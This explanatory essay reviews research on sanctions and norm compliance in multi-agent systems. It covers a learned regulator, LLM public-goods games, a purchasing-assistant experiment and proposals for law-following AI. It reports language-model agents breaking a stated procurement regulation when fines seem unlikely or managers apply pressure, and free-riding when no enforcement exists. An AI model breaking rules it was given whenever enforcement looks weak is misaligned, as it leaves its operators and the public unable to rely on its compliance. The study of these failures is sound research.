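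Peysakhovich and Lerer studied agents with incomplete information in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017). *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapted tit-for-tat to dilemmas that are not between two equal partners. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman divide research on learning agents in social dilemmas into two groups. One relies on reciprocity, for instance by letting agents copy how others treat them. The other changes agents' preferences, for example by making them averse to unequal payoffs, much as economists lower an agent's utility for breaking a norm.

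### A regulator that learns which norm to set

Cheang and colleagues point out that both approaches can fail in an open system, where outsiders build the agents and the rules may forbid agents from harming each other. They instead use a central regulator that learns which norm to set while the other agents learn how to respond.

In the simulation, five players take turns drawing up to 1,500 units each from a shared resource. After every five turns, the resource grows by 0.3*R*(1 − *R*/50,000), where *R* is the amount left. If the resource starts at 20,000 units and every player takes the maximum, they empty it in the fourth round. The regulator sets a limit on consumption and a multiplier that determines how heavily it fines players who exceed the limit. Players see both before choosing how much to take. The regulator's reward is the sum of the players' rewards.

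The first experiment varied how often the regulator could revise the norm, from every 50 turns to every 500, in episodes of up to 1,000 turns. With revisions every 50 turns, total consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode, roughly four-fifths of what the resource would produce if it always stayed at its fastest-growing level. But after about 4,000 episodes, consumption dropped by a third, which Cheang and colleagues tentatively attribute to unstable training. With revisions every 500 turns, consumption never reached the level seen with more frequent revisions. A regulator that acts at most twice per episode has little chance to correct a bad limit and less experience to learn from.

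The second experiment kept the revisions at every 100 turns and fixed the multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. Consumption settled at a higher level with multipliers of 2 and 3 than with 0.5 and 1. Cheang and colleagues suggest that larger fines give learners a clearer signal. If the fine equals the multiplier times the excess, a simpler explanation is possible. An agent that took one unit too many would still gain at 0.5 and would neither gain nor lose at 1, so a utility maximiser would behave in much the same way as the learners. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier brought no noticeable improvement over fixing it.

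Each setting had only ten runs. The players also shared one learned policy, so the results do not show how the regulator would perform with agents from five different designers. Cheang and colleagues don't know whether fines above 3 would continue to help.

### Language models that can reward and punish

A language-model agent sends a description of its situation to a large language model, a system trained to produce text, and carries out the action that the model writes. Such an agent can read an announced threat, so in principle it doesn't have to be punished before it changes its behaviour. But its designer has not given it a payoff table to maximise, and its response to the threat depends on its training.

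In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), seven copies of a model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with sanctions or one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to it. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. The prompts included the rules and the history but no goal.

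The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their design.

| | Average contribution | Rounds in the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
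| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally contributed less than the others, and o1-mini behaved much like a textbook utility maximiser. In the group without sanctions, its explanation was that contributing nothing would give it the highest payoff because the group had no way to enforce cooperation.

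All the models preferred rewards to punishment, whereas people mostly punished. Rewarding leaves the group with more tokens, since a reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence. The low number of punishments doesn't show whether they do, because a threat that works is rarely carried out, and Llama's agents did little that called for punishment. One Llama agent mentioned that a high contribution might influence how others rewarded or punished it.

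The finding that reasoning models cooperate less may not hold for later models, since the tests date from January to March 2025 and developers have since released much stronger ones. Two of the reasoning models also had only one run each, though o1-mini had five.

### Language models that face a fine

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how models behave when their own actions could get their company fined. Twelve models each acted as a purchasing assistant that had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The assistant's instructions were to keep costs low, and they included a regulation on purchases over $1,000.

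Each wording of the regulation either required certified suppliers, stated only that a regulation existed, or said that certification was optional but uncertified suppliers might cost extra. Some versions also mentioned either a small fine ($2,400) with an "unlikely" audit or a large fine ($7,200) with a "likely" audit. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of trials in which the model chose a certified supplier.

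| Model | Required, no fine | Required, small fine | Reported, no fine | Optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 68 |
| Mistral Small | 96 | 84 | 72 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 | 27 |

When the rule required certification and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time, although complying cost $2,400 and the instructions named no penalty. Mentioning a small fine reduced compliance in seven models, while the other five stayed at 100 per cent. (Okamoto and colleagues write that the fine lowered compliance across all models, but their own table contradicts this for a command with a small fine.)

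They compare the effect to that of the fine at the Haifa day-care centres. The same two explanations could apply here, because the sentence that introduced the fine also revealed that an audit was unlikely and that the worst outcome was a payment equal to the saving. An experiment that mentioned the fine but not the chance of an audit could help distinguish between the two explanations.

Cost calculations don't fully explain the models' choices either. A "likely" fine of $7,200 outweighs a saving of $2,400 if the chance of paying it is above one in three, yet Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier in only 18 per cent of trials when the rule was optional. The same model always complied with a bare command. The wording of the rule affected its choices more than the penalty did, roughly the opposite of what we would expect from a selfish agent.

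### When sanctions are absent or about to end

These experiments provide only limited evidence on whether agents would keep complying if sanctions were removed. GPT-4o-mini agents spent about 41 per cent of their rounds in the group without sanctions, yet none of them ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Some models can therefore cooperate without the threat of sanctions. But the agents chose their group, and the sanctioning group stayed open throughout, so sanctions were never actually removed.

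*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) switched off punishment at step 15 of a simulation in which ten agents harvested a shared resource, and cooperation then collapsed faster. These agents followed fixed rules and were used to check that the simulation behaved as expected, so the result doesn't show what language models would do.

Another way to test the effect is to announce the last round, after which nobody can retaliate. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, did this with Qwen 2.5 models in a public-goods game. People's contributions fall from round to round, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose, and did not drop in the final round even when the prompt identified it. However, the models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end. Teo concludes that they respond to the type of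 game and do not reason backwards from its end.

Compliance in the last round could mean that a model is steadfast, or that it didn't notice punishment had become impossible. A model that doesn't notice this may also fail to notice when punishment becomes possible. The behaviour may also be a limitation of these particular models. Teo cites a benchmark of twenty-five models by Affonso, also from 2026, in which models did defect in the last round. A warehouse designer who found that a robot behaved well on its last day would have to test it again whenever the model changed.

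### Agents designed to follow the law

Some legal scholars want developers to build agents that obey the law without the threat of punishment. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and could therefore commit crimes with a computer. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises their proposal, under which such an agent should refuse an illegal act even when it would benefit the person or company the agent works for. The argument draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It assumes that a human agent keeps an independent duty to obey the law, so that an employer can't profit by having someone else break it.

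A law-following agent would be a respectful agent in Boella and van der Torre's terms, with the law as its norm. Okamoto and colleagues' experiments suggest that putting a rule in the instructions is not enough to create one. Pressure from managers, among other things, caused large failures of compliance across their twelve models, and a law-following agent would have to refuse an employer's illegal orders.

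One objection is that developers should make AI systems do what people want instead of what the law says, since a system that does what people want will obey clearly good laws anyway. In an exchange about *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the proposal, the reply is that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it and pursue their own objectives. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that following the law is better than following people's wishes. A stronger reason to follow the law, at least for the warehouse, is that outsiders can check a robot's behaviour against a published rule much more easily than they can check whether it understood what everybody wanted.

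*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises two other difficulties. First, legislators wrote existing laws for people, and an act that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI systems do it very quickly or in large numbers. For example, many trading agents might learn to get around rules that keep human traders from manipulating a market. Second, many laws depend on intention. A person who walks out with a drill may not be a thief if he meant to bring it back, but it isn't clear how to apply that test to a robot.

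The proposal is still at an early stage. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats whether and why AI agents should be law-abiding as an open question for the new field of legal alignment. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion without claiming a consensus.

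Other designers may not want law-following robots, since a robot that refused to skip the return trip would be worth less to the newcomer's designer. Somebody would have to penalise designers who send in lawless robots, or keep those robots out. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, favour a similar check for government, which they think should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them any of its power. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiments, neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained their models predicted which models would comply, so an inspector would have to test each robot under the pressures it will face in the warehouse before letting it in.
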